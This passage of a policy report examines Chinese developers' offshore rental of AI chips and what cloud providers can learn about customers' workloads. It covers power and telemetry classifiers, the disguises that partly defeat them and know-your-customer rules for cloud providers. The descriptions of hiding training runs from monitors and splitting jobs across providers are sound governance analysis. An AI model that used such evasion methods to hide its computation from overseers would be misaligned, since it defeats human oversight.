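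Electricity capacity gives a firmer estimate of the number of chips at one site. *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia. A modern AI chip and its share of the server draw about 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, so 18 megawatts is enough for 9,000 to 12,000 chips. A single customer using all of them could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in five to seven months.

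The best evidence of how much the rented chips matter is the delay companies expect without them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites people familiar with two of the companies. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but would expect to need a year or more if it lost all overseas computing. Z.AI, another leading developer, had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the new US restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later.

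The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's figure assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the US rule of November 2026 allows some rentals and lets providers' suppliers apply for licences. Z.AI was already behind schedule for other reasons, including that American developers had become better at stopping others from distilling their models. Meanwhile, it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that Z.AI says performs as well as models with two or three trillion. Better design may make up for some of the lost computing.

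Chinese chips could replace more of this rented computing. Huxiu's *中美芯片博弈升级* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese business site, reports that Z.AI already runs models for its users on a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips, and that the delivery company Meituan has trained a large model entirely on domestic hardware. But domestic chips are less efficient. In the later stages of training very large models, Huawei's Ascend 910C achieves 30% to 35% of its peak speed, compared with 40% to 50% for Nvidia's H100. Even if the two chips had the same peak speed, a developer would need 14% to 67% more Huawei chips to do the same work.

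Supply is the more immediate problem. DeepSeek plans a cluster of 160,000 chips in Inner Mongolia, but Huxiu does not expect it to start operating until 2027 or 2028. After releasing K3, Moonshot had so little spare computing power that it stopped accepting new users for a time, and a company that short of computing power cannot easily give up its rented chips.

### Does renting defeat the controls or strengthen them?

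Critics of offshore rental argue that it defeats the purpose of US chip export controls, which is to slow China's development of advanced AI, because a model trained in Malaysia is just as capable as one trained in Shanghai. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took this view in a September 2026 essay. He called on the US to act against remote access as well as smuggling and distillation, and predicted that such measures could considerably widen the US lead over China within three to five years. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and would benefit from these measures.

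If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on rented Blackwell chips, as Kratsios suspects, the model is evidence for the critics' view, because the controls would have failed to stop a Chinese start-up from coming close to the best American models. The controls may still have raised Moonshot's costs and limited how many users it could serve.

Others argue that renting keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The chips stay outside China, where the provider can switch them off, and the money goes to American chipmakers and their customers. Chinese developers also have less reason to pay for Huawei to develop better chips. Heim and Egan made part of this case in 2023, arguing that cloud access gives the US more control than a sale does. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia earns more when it can sell to more customers, has argued more broadly for loose controls. He says American companies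 competing abroad help to hold back Chinese rivals.

The events of November 2026 showed that the dependence described in this second view is real. If Moonshot's estimate is right, the US government can roughly halve the pace of the company's major model releases by cutting off its foreign computing. It could not have done that if Moonshot had owned the same chips in Beijing.

However, this control is slower and weaker than "switch them off" suggests. DayOne gave itself 90 days to end its relationship with Speedmatrix, and a developer that knows a cut-off is coming can use that time to finish a training run and download the model. The US also has to know which customers are Chinese, and nothing in the name Apex Enterprise Solutions shows that the company belongs to Alibaba.

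Threatening to withdraw access also reduces Chinese companies' dependence on rented chips. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is already moving from rented computing to its own clusters of domestic chips, according to Huxiu. If the US cuts customers off more often, more of them will do the same. Those that cannot get enough domestic chips may turn to smugglers, as the high price of the Qingyang servers suggests. The US has even less control over smuggled chips than over rented ones.

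Whether the US should cut off rentals depends most on how quickly China can make enough good chips of its own. If that takes five years or more, a cutoff now could slow Chinese developers through several generations of models, and the critics have the better case. If it takes only a year or two, the US would gain a short delay and lose customers who might otherwise have stayed dependent. Evidence from late 2026 somewhat favours the longer estimate, because even well-funded developers such as DeepSeek were still waiting for large domestic clusters, and Moonshot was still looking for Nvidia chips in Europe.

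## What can a provider learn about its customers' calculations?

Any limit on what people may do with rented chips depends on what the provider can find out. A provider owns the machines, the network and the electricity meter, so it can learn a lot about a job without opening the customer's files. It can usually tell how large the job is, and often what kind it is, but not what the customer wants the result for.

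### What is visible from outside

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. The table summarises their findings.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, card details, internet address, log-in times | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Almost impossible |
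| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the job runs less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, but the job runs less efficiently |
| The job's code, data and settings | No | Does not apply |

Providers don't inspect customers' code and data, mainly as a matter of policy, except with the customer's permission, to keep the service running, or when the law compels them.

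What a provider can measure also depends on the type of machine it rents out. On most machines, the provider can take readings from inside the chips using a layer of software that runs beneath the customer's. On a "bare metal" machine, the customer controls all the software, so the provider may lose those readings. It can still measure network traffic and electricity use, because it controls the network and pays for the power.

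None of this information shows what a calculation is for. A password search might show up as many busy chips that hardly communicate, but the provider would not know whose passwords they were.

### How much could the customer have computed?

The bill sets a ceiling on the amount of computing a customer can have done:

C_max = n × t × p

Here n is the number of chips, t is the time in seconds and p is the peak speed of one chip. The real total is always lower than the product of the three.

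Suppose a customer rents 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 45 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. At the higher speed, the 64 chips can do at most 5 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. The customer therefore cannot have trained a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on those chips, whatever code they ran, though a run of 10^23 FLOP is quite possible.

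The provider has to assume that the job used the fastest number format it could have. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's older A100 as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers. A provider that assumed 16-bit numbers would set the ceiling for an 8-bit job at half the correct value.

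The ceiling is a poor estimate of how much computation a customer did. DeepSeek-V3's training achieved about 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak, and Trinity Large's about a tenth of its chips' peak, so the ceiling would overstate those runs by a factor of six to ten. It is much more useful for ruling customers out. A customer who used fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours, which cost about $3.5 million at $2.50 an hour, cannot have reached 10^25 FLOP with that provider. A provider can therefore rule out the great majority of its customers without looking at their work.

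Very few customers rent enough chips for the largest runs. Heim and colleagues calculated that reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s running at 34% of their peak. That looks too high, since the same calculation with the H100's 16-bit peak gives about 38,000, but few customers rent even that many.

A customer who divides a job among several providers could stay under the ceiling at each. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers also record how fast a customer is computing. A customer who rents 20,000 chips for two days has used less than a million chip-hours, but may be doing one part of a much larger run.

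Providers can get closer to the true figure by measuring how busy the chips are, using counters built into AI chips. An electricity meter is less useful for counting operations, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much computing an operator could hide from an inspector who had only a power meter. On A100s, the worst case was 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format, a figure that can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. In the worst case, a power meter alone therefore adds little to what the bill already shows. The hidden share fell to 5.9% when the inspector could also rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions.

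### Working out the type of job

The ceiling does not show whether a customer trained one large model, trained ten small ones, or ran a finished model for its users. Workload classification is an attempt to distinguish these uses by signs visible from outside.

Power draw is one sign of what a customer is running. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days to months, while the load from inference varies unpredictably with users' requests. Network traffic is another sign, because the chips in a training run exchange data in a regular pattern and have little contact with the outside internet. Ansari mentions a third: in AI work, an unusually high share of a chip's instructions multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total.

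Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could use these signs:

1. The provider lists the machines and cluster sizes it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. There may be only a few.
2. It collects readings from known jobs on those machines. Providers with similar machines could pool their data.
3. It uses the readings to set rules for telling jobs apart. These can be simple limits or a classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples.
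4. When a customer asks for one of the listed clusters, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the cluster is for. It then compares the answer with the classifier's result, and investigates if the classifier is unsure.

Checking whether a job looks like the one the customer declared is easier than identifying it with no description. A false declaration is also useful evidence later, because it is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

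The rules need regular updating because training methods change. Reflection's Beam model, for example, used most of its chip-hours for reinforcement learning. At that stage, the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is the same kind of work as answering users. A classifier that learned only from older training runs might mistake most of Beam's training for inference.

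### How accurate are the classifiers?

In April 2026 Ansari reported that classifiers could identify AI training with 95% accuracy when customers did not disguise their work, but that no one had systematically tested the classifiers against customers who did.

*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 95% accuracy in identifying which of 26 types of neural network a job was running. It used summaries of seven readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken over the whole job. The data came from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which reported 93% accuracy from one minute of readings. Random guessing would get about 4%, so outside readings clearly contain a lot of information. But all 3,430 jobs in the data were AI training jobs that the researchers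 had run and labelled themselves, so the result does not show that a provider could tell AI training from other work, such as weather models and film effects.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether monitoring can distinguish a chip that is training a model from one doing anything else, which is closer to what a provider needs to know. They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, using at most eight chips at a time. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they took nine readings that the chips already provide, so the monitoring did not slow the jobs down.

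Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time when judging 30 seconds of readings at a time. It mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. When the researchers left one chip model out of its examples, it still correctly classified more than 99% of undisguised work on that chip.

Rahman and Tajdari also ran the test that Ansari had found missing. Over five rounds, they disguised training in new ways and then improved the classifier. It learned to recognise every disguise it had seen examples of, but it detected only 43% to 87% of training hidden by the hardest new disguises, which were designed with full knowledge of how the previous version worked. When training used several chips at once, it detected at least 99.6% of disguised work it had no examples of. This is encouraging for spotting large runs, although one machine with eight chips is much smaller than a cluster of 2,048.

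Other researchers have tried sensors outside the chip. These are meant for a government inspector who does not trust the owner of a data centre, since the owner could falsify the chip's own readings. A provider could install them too, but it needs them less because its customers do not control the machines.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and sorted them into training, inference and non-AI jobs with 97% accuracy. They then tried four disguises, testing each one with a classifier trained on examples of the other three. This method detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a special rule raised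 the figure for the fourth to at least 98%.

Disguises also cost the customer money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warned that many methods of this kind look easy to fool, for instance by someone willing to train 20% more slowly. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28% to 69%, which would raise the rental bill by about 39% at the low end and more than triple it at the high end. The slowest disguise would have raised the cost of training Trinity Large from at most $8 million to at most $26 million. It would add less than $2,000 to the cost of the $770 fine-tuning job, which is too little to be an obstacle.

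A sensor for a whole data centre would be cheaper to install than one for every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. They detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise hid 73% of five-minute periods, but the method caught 87% of the disguised runs after a full day. In a small test, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more computing.

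These results come from simulated power readings, so they need confirmation in a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues also note that other repetitive work, including some inference, can look like training. A provider that rents one building to hundreds of customers would also have to work out whose job caused the pattern.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that uses a chip's supply current to check whether it is running the declared work. The detector learned only from recordings of the permitted work and raised an alarm when the chip did anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that Kimpson inserted into ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

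That result is impressive for one chip, but at the same rate a provider with 1,000 chips would get more than 100 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also found that the detector could miss training without warning if the original recordings were faulty. The approach works better for a customer who runs one stable service than for a research team that tries something new every day.

### Most flagged customers would be innocent

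Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. A provider might have 10,000 large customers, 10 of whom are misusing its service, and monitoring that detects 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 2% of innocent customers. It would flag 9 or 10 of the guilty customers and about 200 innocent ones, so more than 95% of the flagged customers would have done nothing wrong.

The provider can improve on this, as the table shows. Each row changes one thing about the first.

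| Situation | Guilty customers flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check of all 10,000 customers | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Disguises cut detection to 43% | 4.3 | 200 | 2% |
| Billing records first rule out 9,500 innocent customers | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| A second, independent check of everyone flagged | 9 | 4 | 69% |

Billing records help so much because a provider can use them to rule out innocent customers with almost no effort. This works only when the misuse needs many chips. A provider looking for small fine-tuning jobs can rule out hardly anyone from billing records.

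The second check has to use different evidence, such as a conversation with the customer or a search of company registers. Running the same classifier again would mostly flag the same customers, because their work would still have the features that made it look unusual the first time.

How a provider treats flagged customers matters more than how many it flags. If each review takes one day, one employee could review 209 customers in about a year, which a large provider can easily afford. If the provider shuts down flagged accounts automatically, about 200 innocent businesses lose access to their rented computers. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a provider reports the results to a regulator.

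Real monitoring would also run continuously, and Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% applies to each 30 seconds of readings. A day contains 2,880 such periods, so a chip that never trained a model would produce about 88 false alarms a day. Some customers with unusual work would probably set off alarms constantly, while others never would. A provider would have to combine many readings before flagging anyone, as Kimpson and colleagues did in their day-long test. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a provider can also make the classifier more cautious, though it will then miss more training.

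The example also favors the provider because the experiments measured how well classifiers detect training, and most training is legitimate. A perfect training detector would flag every honest AI developer among the provider's customers. Nobody has measured how well outside signs detect misuse itself, and they probably can't detect misuse that depends on the customer's identity or purpose.

### Confidential computing

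A provider can ordinarily look inside a customer's job but chooses not to. Confidential computing removes that ability. The processor encrypts the job's memory with keys that the provider's software never has, and the machine also encrypts data moving between its chips. The provider can still start or stop the job but cannot read or alter it.

So that customers can confirm the protection is on, the hardware produces a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the software it loaded at startup. Customers can check the signature against the chip manufacturer's before sending any data.

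Honest customers have good reasons to use encryption that keeps the provider from reading their data. A hospital may need to keep patients' records from the provider's staff. An AI developer may have spent millions of dollars on a model that anyone with access to the machine's memory could copy. Encryption also protects customers from a government that orders the provider to hand over their data, because the provider has nothing readable to give.

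The slowdown from confidential computing is now small enough for many uses. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of 1% to 3% for well-configured inference on Nvidia's B200 chips, and 30% to 40% for badly configured inference. Their company, Confidential.ai, appears to have a commercial interest in low figures. On the older H100, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a loss of 4% to 8%, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 11.5% to 20.2%. The differences probably reflect the chips, models and settings as much as who did the measuring.

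Protecting training reduces performance more because the chips exchange so much data. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 10% to 13% on one machine with eight chips. They did not test training across several machines, where the loss could be larger. An extra 10% to 13% on the cost of DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training run would be about $560,000 to $725,000.

A provider would still have some information about calculations run under confidential computing. It has to bill for the chips, so it knows how many a customer uses and for how long. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption did not increase the chips' energy use, which suggests that classifiers based on power would still work. However, Nvidia switches off some of its detailed measuring tools in this mode, so the provider may see less of what happens inside the chip.

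The protection also has limits against the provider. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes attacks published in 2025 that extracted secrets from protected machines. These attacks required physical access, which a provider's technicians have.

### Could a customer prove what it ran?

The same technology might let customers prove a specific fact about their work without revealing anything else about their code or data. The customer already receives an attestation of what software the machine loaded. It could pass a similar report to the provider or a regulator as evidence that it ran a particular safety test, for example, or left a certain dataset out of training.

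Heim and colleagues thought such methods promising in 2024, but noted that nobody had fully validated them in commercial use. They cite one method for proving what data went into a model that required the customer to show sensitive data to the person checking. In 2026 Ansari still counted cryptographic proof of training among the least mature tools. Kimpson and colleagues mention a separate weakness in one type of mathematical proof that a model answered a request. A superficial imitation of the model can pass this check using little computation.

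Even a sound proof covers only the software or job it describes. If the attested software is a general-purpose operating system, the customer can run almost anything on it afterwards. A proof about one job does not cover the customer's other jobs, but billing records could help limit how large those might be. If a customer rented 100,000 chip-hours and proved that permitted jobs used 98,000 of them, only 2,000 would be left for anything else. That is too little for a large training run, but more than six times what the $770 fine-tuning job used.

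Proofs would suit customers who want to show they are following the rules, such as an AI developer that has promised a regulator to run certain tests. A customer with something to hide would not offer one unless a law or the provider's terms required it.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Providers already have most of the data needed for monitoring, because they use it for billing and maintenance. Objections therefore tend to be about what else providers might do with it.

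One objection to outside readings is that they can reveal more than they seem to. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design and parameters of AI models from physical signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text from which parts of a model were active. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their readings never touch a customer's parameters or data. One reading a second reveals much less than the 10 million a second that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded. But Tang and colleagues distinguished 26 types of neural network using about nine readings a second, so even slow readings can reveal something about a model's design. A sensible provider would take only as many readings as the classifier needs and delete them soon afterwards. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings.

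AI developers also worry about competitors. Google builds its own AI models, and Microsoft and Amazon have close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. A rival would like to know when a developer started a large training run and how many chips it is using, and the provider's billing department already knows both. Monitoring would increase the risk if it spread this information more widely. A provider could limit access to a small team that has no part in its AI business. Sharing records with other providers is harder to justify and might break competition law.

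Customers outside the United States also worry that monitoring records could end up with the US government. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. The EU's top court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. If only American providers monitored their customers, some foreign customers, including those most worth monitoring, would switch to providers in other countries.

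Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to a government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. If the customer is in an allied country, the provider could report to that country's government instead of the US government. That might satisfy a customer in Germany, but it would not help one in a country that has no such agreement with the United States.

The strength of these objections depends on the size of the job a provider is looking for. To find training runs above 10^25 FLOP, a provider needs little more than its billing records and a few questions to a small number of very large customers, most of which have lawyers and can protect their own interests. To find someone spending $770 to make an open model more dangerous, it would have to read the code and data of almost everyone who rents an AI chip. Heim and colleagues consider such inspection unacceptable,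 and any customer could prevent it by using confidential computing.

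## What would a know-your-customer law require of cloud providers?

A know-your-customer (KYC) law would require cloud providers to identify their customers, much as banks have had to do for decades. A provider can find out who is paying for a calculation, though it usually cannot tell what the calculation is for. The US government has been working on KYC rules for cloud providers since January 2021 and still has none in force.

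### How the checks work in banking

US banks check their customers in several steps, which Egan and Heim took as their model:

1. The bank identifies each new customer and verifies the details, for instance against a passport or a company register.
2. If the customer is a company, the bank finds its beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it.
3. The bank judges how risky the customer is and asks the riskier ones for more information.
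4. It watches the account for changes, such as a corner shop that suddenly receives $400,000 from abroad.
5. It reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

The history of these checks suggests that a law achieves little until regulators enforce it. US banks had to file reports from 1972, but regulators did not enforce this for more than a decade, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

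Bank customers adapted as well. Banks have to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people split larger sums into smaller deposits. The US has since made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in itself. Other people hid behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. In January 2024 FinCEN began requiring companies to name their beneficial owners, but in March 2025 it exempted those formed in the United States.

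The checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The 2024 federal budget set aside $229 million for FinCEN, less than 1% of the U.S. figure, so nearly all the cost falls on the banks and their customers.

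The benefits of this spending are much less clear. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That figure excludes any crime the checks deterred, which is very hard to measure.

### Egan and Heim's scheme for AI chips

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed applying these steps to a small number of very large customers. The checks would start when a customer's total computing approached a threshold, which they suggested setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, by Epoch AI's later estimate). The scheme would cover both American and foreign customers, and Egan and Heim considered extending it to technology companies that train models on their own chips.

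For each of these customers, the provider would collect proof of incorporation and the directors' names and check both against government registers. It would also record the name, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner. The customer would have to describe the job in general terms and name anyone else it planned to rent the chips to. The provider would then check whether the pattern of use matched the description.

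Providers would report a customer to the government only if it matched a high-risk profile. The suggested warning signs include being on a US sanctions list, unclear funding, large flows of data to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing than the best current models need. Another suggested sign, a senior manager's current affiliation with a research institution in such a country, is very broad and could flag an ordinary company whose chief scientist also teaches at a Chinese university.

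The government could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access. Egan and Heim also borrowed two ideas from banking. They wanted substantial penalties for providers that deliberately ignored the rules, and they suggested rewards for employees who reported violations.

The provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that it could finish the checks before the customer reached 100%. A customer who reached the threshold before the checks were finished would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers would be either far above the threshold or far below it. That was reasonable in 2023 but looks less so now, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 46% of the GPT-4 figure, just under the first warning level.

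Structuring is also possible with computing, since a customer can split a job among several providers. To catch this, Egan and Heim suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. The method would still miss a customer who used a different front company at each provider.

They also wanted other countries to adopt the same rules. Cloud computing has no equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 group of rich countries set up in 1989 to write common standards for banks and to list countries that fail to meet them.

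### Two executive orders and an unfinished rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It told the Commerce Department to write identification and record-keeping rules for US providers that deal with foreigners (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*, 2021). The concern at the time was foreign hackers, who rented American machines, attacked from them and moved to others before investigators could get the records. If the hackers had rented through a foreign reseller, there might be no records.

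Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21, but did not propose a rule until after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under that order, US providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking, and to make sure that their foreign resellers verified customers too.

Executive Order 14110 left the Commerce Department to decide which models it covered. Until the department did so, the order applied to any model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train on a very large cluster in a single data centre. A training run of any size would not have met this definition if it was divided among several sites.

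The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a proposed rule to carry out both orders. Commerce published it on 29 January and took comments until 29 April.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instructions behind the AI training reports and the foreign resellers' checks. Order 13984 remained in place, so Commerce could still finish the central part of the rule, which requires providers to verify their own foreign customers.

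The Department of Commerce has not finalized its proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists its status as "processing consultation" since April 2024. As of December 2026, nearly six years after Order 13984, US cloud providers have no general legal duty to verify their customers' identities.

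### What the 2024 rule would have required

The rule would have applied to every American company that offers infrastructure as a service, including resellers, but not to their foreign subsidiaries. It had no minimum size, so even a free trial or a single small server would have counted.

Each provider would have had to write a "customer identification program". At a minimum, it would collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the internet addresses used to reach the account. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too much work.

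The provider would have to collect these details from everyone, since it could not otherwise tell who was foreign. It would have to verify them only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner would be anyone who exercised "substantial control" over the customer or owned at least 25% of it.

Providers could verify customers with or without documents, as long as they could form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Their programmes would have to cover what happens when a check fails, including when the provider would refuse or close an account and how a legitimate customer could correct a mistake. Providers would have to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Once a year they would have to certify to Commerce that the programme was up to date and report how often they had been unable to verify a customer.

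A foreign reseller would need a programme that met the same standards. If a US provider received evidence that a reseller had no such programme or did not follow it, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

The AI training report would be short, giving the customer's details and stating that the training run existed. The provider would have to file one if it knew about the run, had good reason to know, or deliberately ignored the signs. The rule gave no size threshold. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions separately so that it could change them as AI developed.

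Under the rule, the Secretary of Commerce could also ban or restrict accounts after an investigation, a power that Order 13984 calls "special measures". A ban or restriction could apply to a particular foreign person, or to customers in a country where many people used American cloud services for hacking. The Secretary would first have to consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. A measure would take effect 30 days after publication.

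A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification rules by showing that it followed good security practices to deter abuse. This might have suited a company already good at detecting fraud. Anyone who broke the rule faced civil penalties, or criminal penalties if they did so deliberately.

### What it would have cost

BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure covers a core group of US providers. The higher one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them did not resell cloud services. It could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers keep that information secret.

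The costs for each company are easier to work out from the staff time that BIS assumed:

- Writing the programme would take an operations manager about two weeks.
- Helping foreign resellers to set up their own programmes would take about three weeks, plus ten hours of a lawyer's time.
- Updating the programme would take between half a week and two weeks each time, plus two or three days for a lawyer. A company might need one to three updates a year.

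A provider with at least one foreign reseller would therefore spend roughly 6 to 13 weeks of staff time in its first full year, not counting customer checks. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is about $37,000 to $78,000, which would be negligible for Amazon but noticeable for a hosting company with ten employees.

Checking customers adds a cost that grows with the number of accounts. If each check took 15 minutes of staff time, a provider with 1,000 new foreign customers a year would spend 250 hours, or $37,500 at $150 an hour. A provider with a million new customers would spend $37.5 million, so a large provider would automate most of the work.

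### The objections

The companies that commented on the rule mostly accepted its purpose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud companies and many of their customers, acknowledged the national security concerns behind it. The disagreements were about who would have to do the work and whether it would help.

i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from a group of mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, which objected that the rule's scope and standards were unclear. BIS had tried to limit the burden on such companies. An American reseller could adopt its supplier's programme instead of writing one, and a company with few risky services could run simpler checks. That flexibility makes the rule cheaper to follow but also vaguer. A small company without a compliance department might prefer a fixed list of documents,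 because it could then be sure that it had done enough.

The complaint about scope is largely justified. BIS's definition of infrastructure as a service covered companies that store copies of websites around the world to make them load faster, as well as companies that translate website names into internet addresses. Neither service is much use for training a model or cracking a password. BIS included them because hackers use them. Covering them makes sense for Order 13984 but does nothing to control large calculations.

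The scope of the duty to report AI training was also unclear. *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that the duty applied to any transaction that "results or could result in" the training of a covered model. Almost any rental of a large cluster could result in such training. A clear threshold would have solved most of the problem, because providers could then have used their billing records to rule out all but the largest customers.

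Several commenters raised privacy concerns in 2021, asking Commerce to make the rule compatible with European and Californian data protection law. BIS replied that these laws either did not protect the information or made exceptions that would apply. The rule would also have required providers to let only employees who needed the records see them. Even so, it would have created large new files of names, addresses and payment details, which are worth stealing. Egan and Heim's scheme would collect much more sensitive information, such as home addresses and identity numbers, but from far fewer people.

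Some of the 2021 commenters warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries, especially if they feared special measures might cut them off. Egan and Heim saw the same risk in any US-only scheme, but thought the United States could persuade other countries to join, if necessary by threatening to withhold chips. That threat was strong in 2023 and still works on countries that want Nvidia's best products, but it weakens as Chinese chips improve.

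Other commenters doubted that checks would work at all, because hackers are skilled enough to get past them. They are probably right about foreign intelligence services, which can supply their staff with genuine passports and real companies, but the argument is less convincing for criminals who need accounts in bulk. Storm-1152 created about 750 million false Microsoft accounts, so a check that added one dollar to the cost of each account would have cost it about $750 million. AI may reduce that cost, since models were already getting better at passing identity checks in 2025.

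### Which cases would the rule have caught?

The cases described earlier show how much the answer depends on who the customer is and where the chips are.

| Case | Would someone have had to verify the customer? |
|---|---|
| Charles Parks, mining through invented companies | No. He was American, so the providers only had to record what he told them. |
| A thief in a hijacked account | No. The real owner had already passed any check. |
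| Shenzhen University, buying AWS time through a Chinese intermediary | Yes. The intermediary would have had to do it. |
| Alibaba, renting from Megaspeed in Malaysia | No. Megaspeed was a foreign company renting out its own chips. |
| Moonshot, if it leased chips from a European neocloud | No, even if the neocloud were an American company's subsidiary. |
| A foreigner who spends $770 on making an open model more dangerous | Yes, but the provider would not have to ask what the job was for. |

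The rule would therefore have missed Parks and nearly all of the offshore renting by Chinese companies, which involved far more computing than the other cases. Whether it would have caught the Shenzhen University case depends on the reseller duty, which lost its legal basis when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

A check would not have stopped the university from renting either, because the rule only required providers to identify their customers, and they could still rent to Chinese ones. Egan and Heim therefore wanted to combine KYC with a change in export law that would stop companies on the US Entity List from renting above the threshold without a licence.

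Front companies are another problem. Suppose Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, had rented from an American provider. The rule required providers to look for individuals who owned 25% of the customer, but Alibaba's shares belong to many investors, so there might be no such person. The provider would then have had to name whoever had "substantial control", and BIS was still asking for advice on what that phrase meant. The provider could have followed the rule exactly and recorded only the names of a few managers in Singapore. Egan and Heim's scheme would probably have done better here because providers would ask directly about ties to a country of concern.

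### Later American bills

California came closer than Washington to passing a law like Egan and Heim's scheme. SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, had a clause covering operators of computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. Operators would have had to act whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million.

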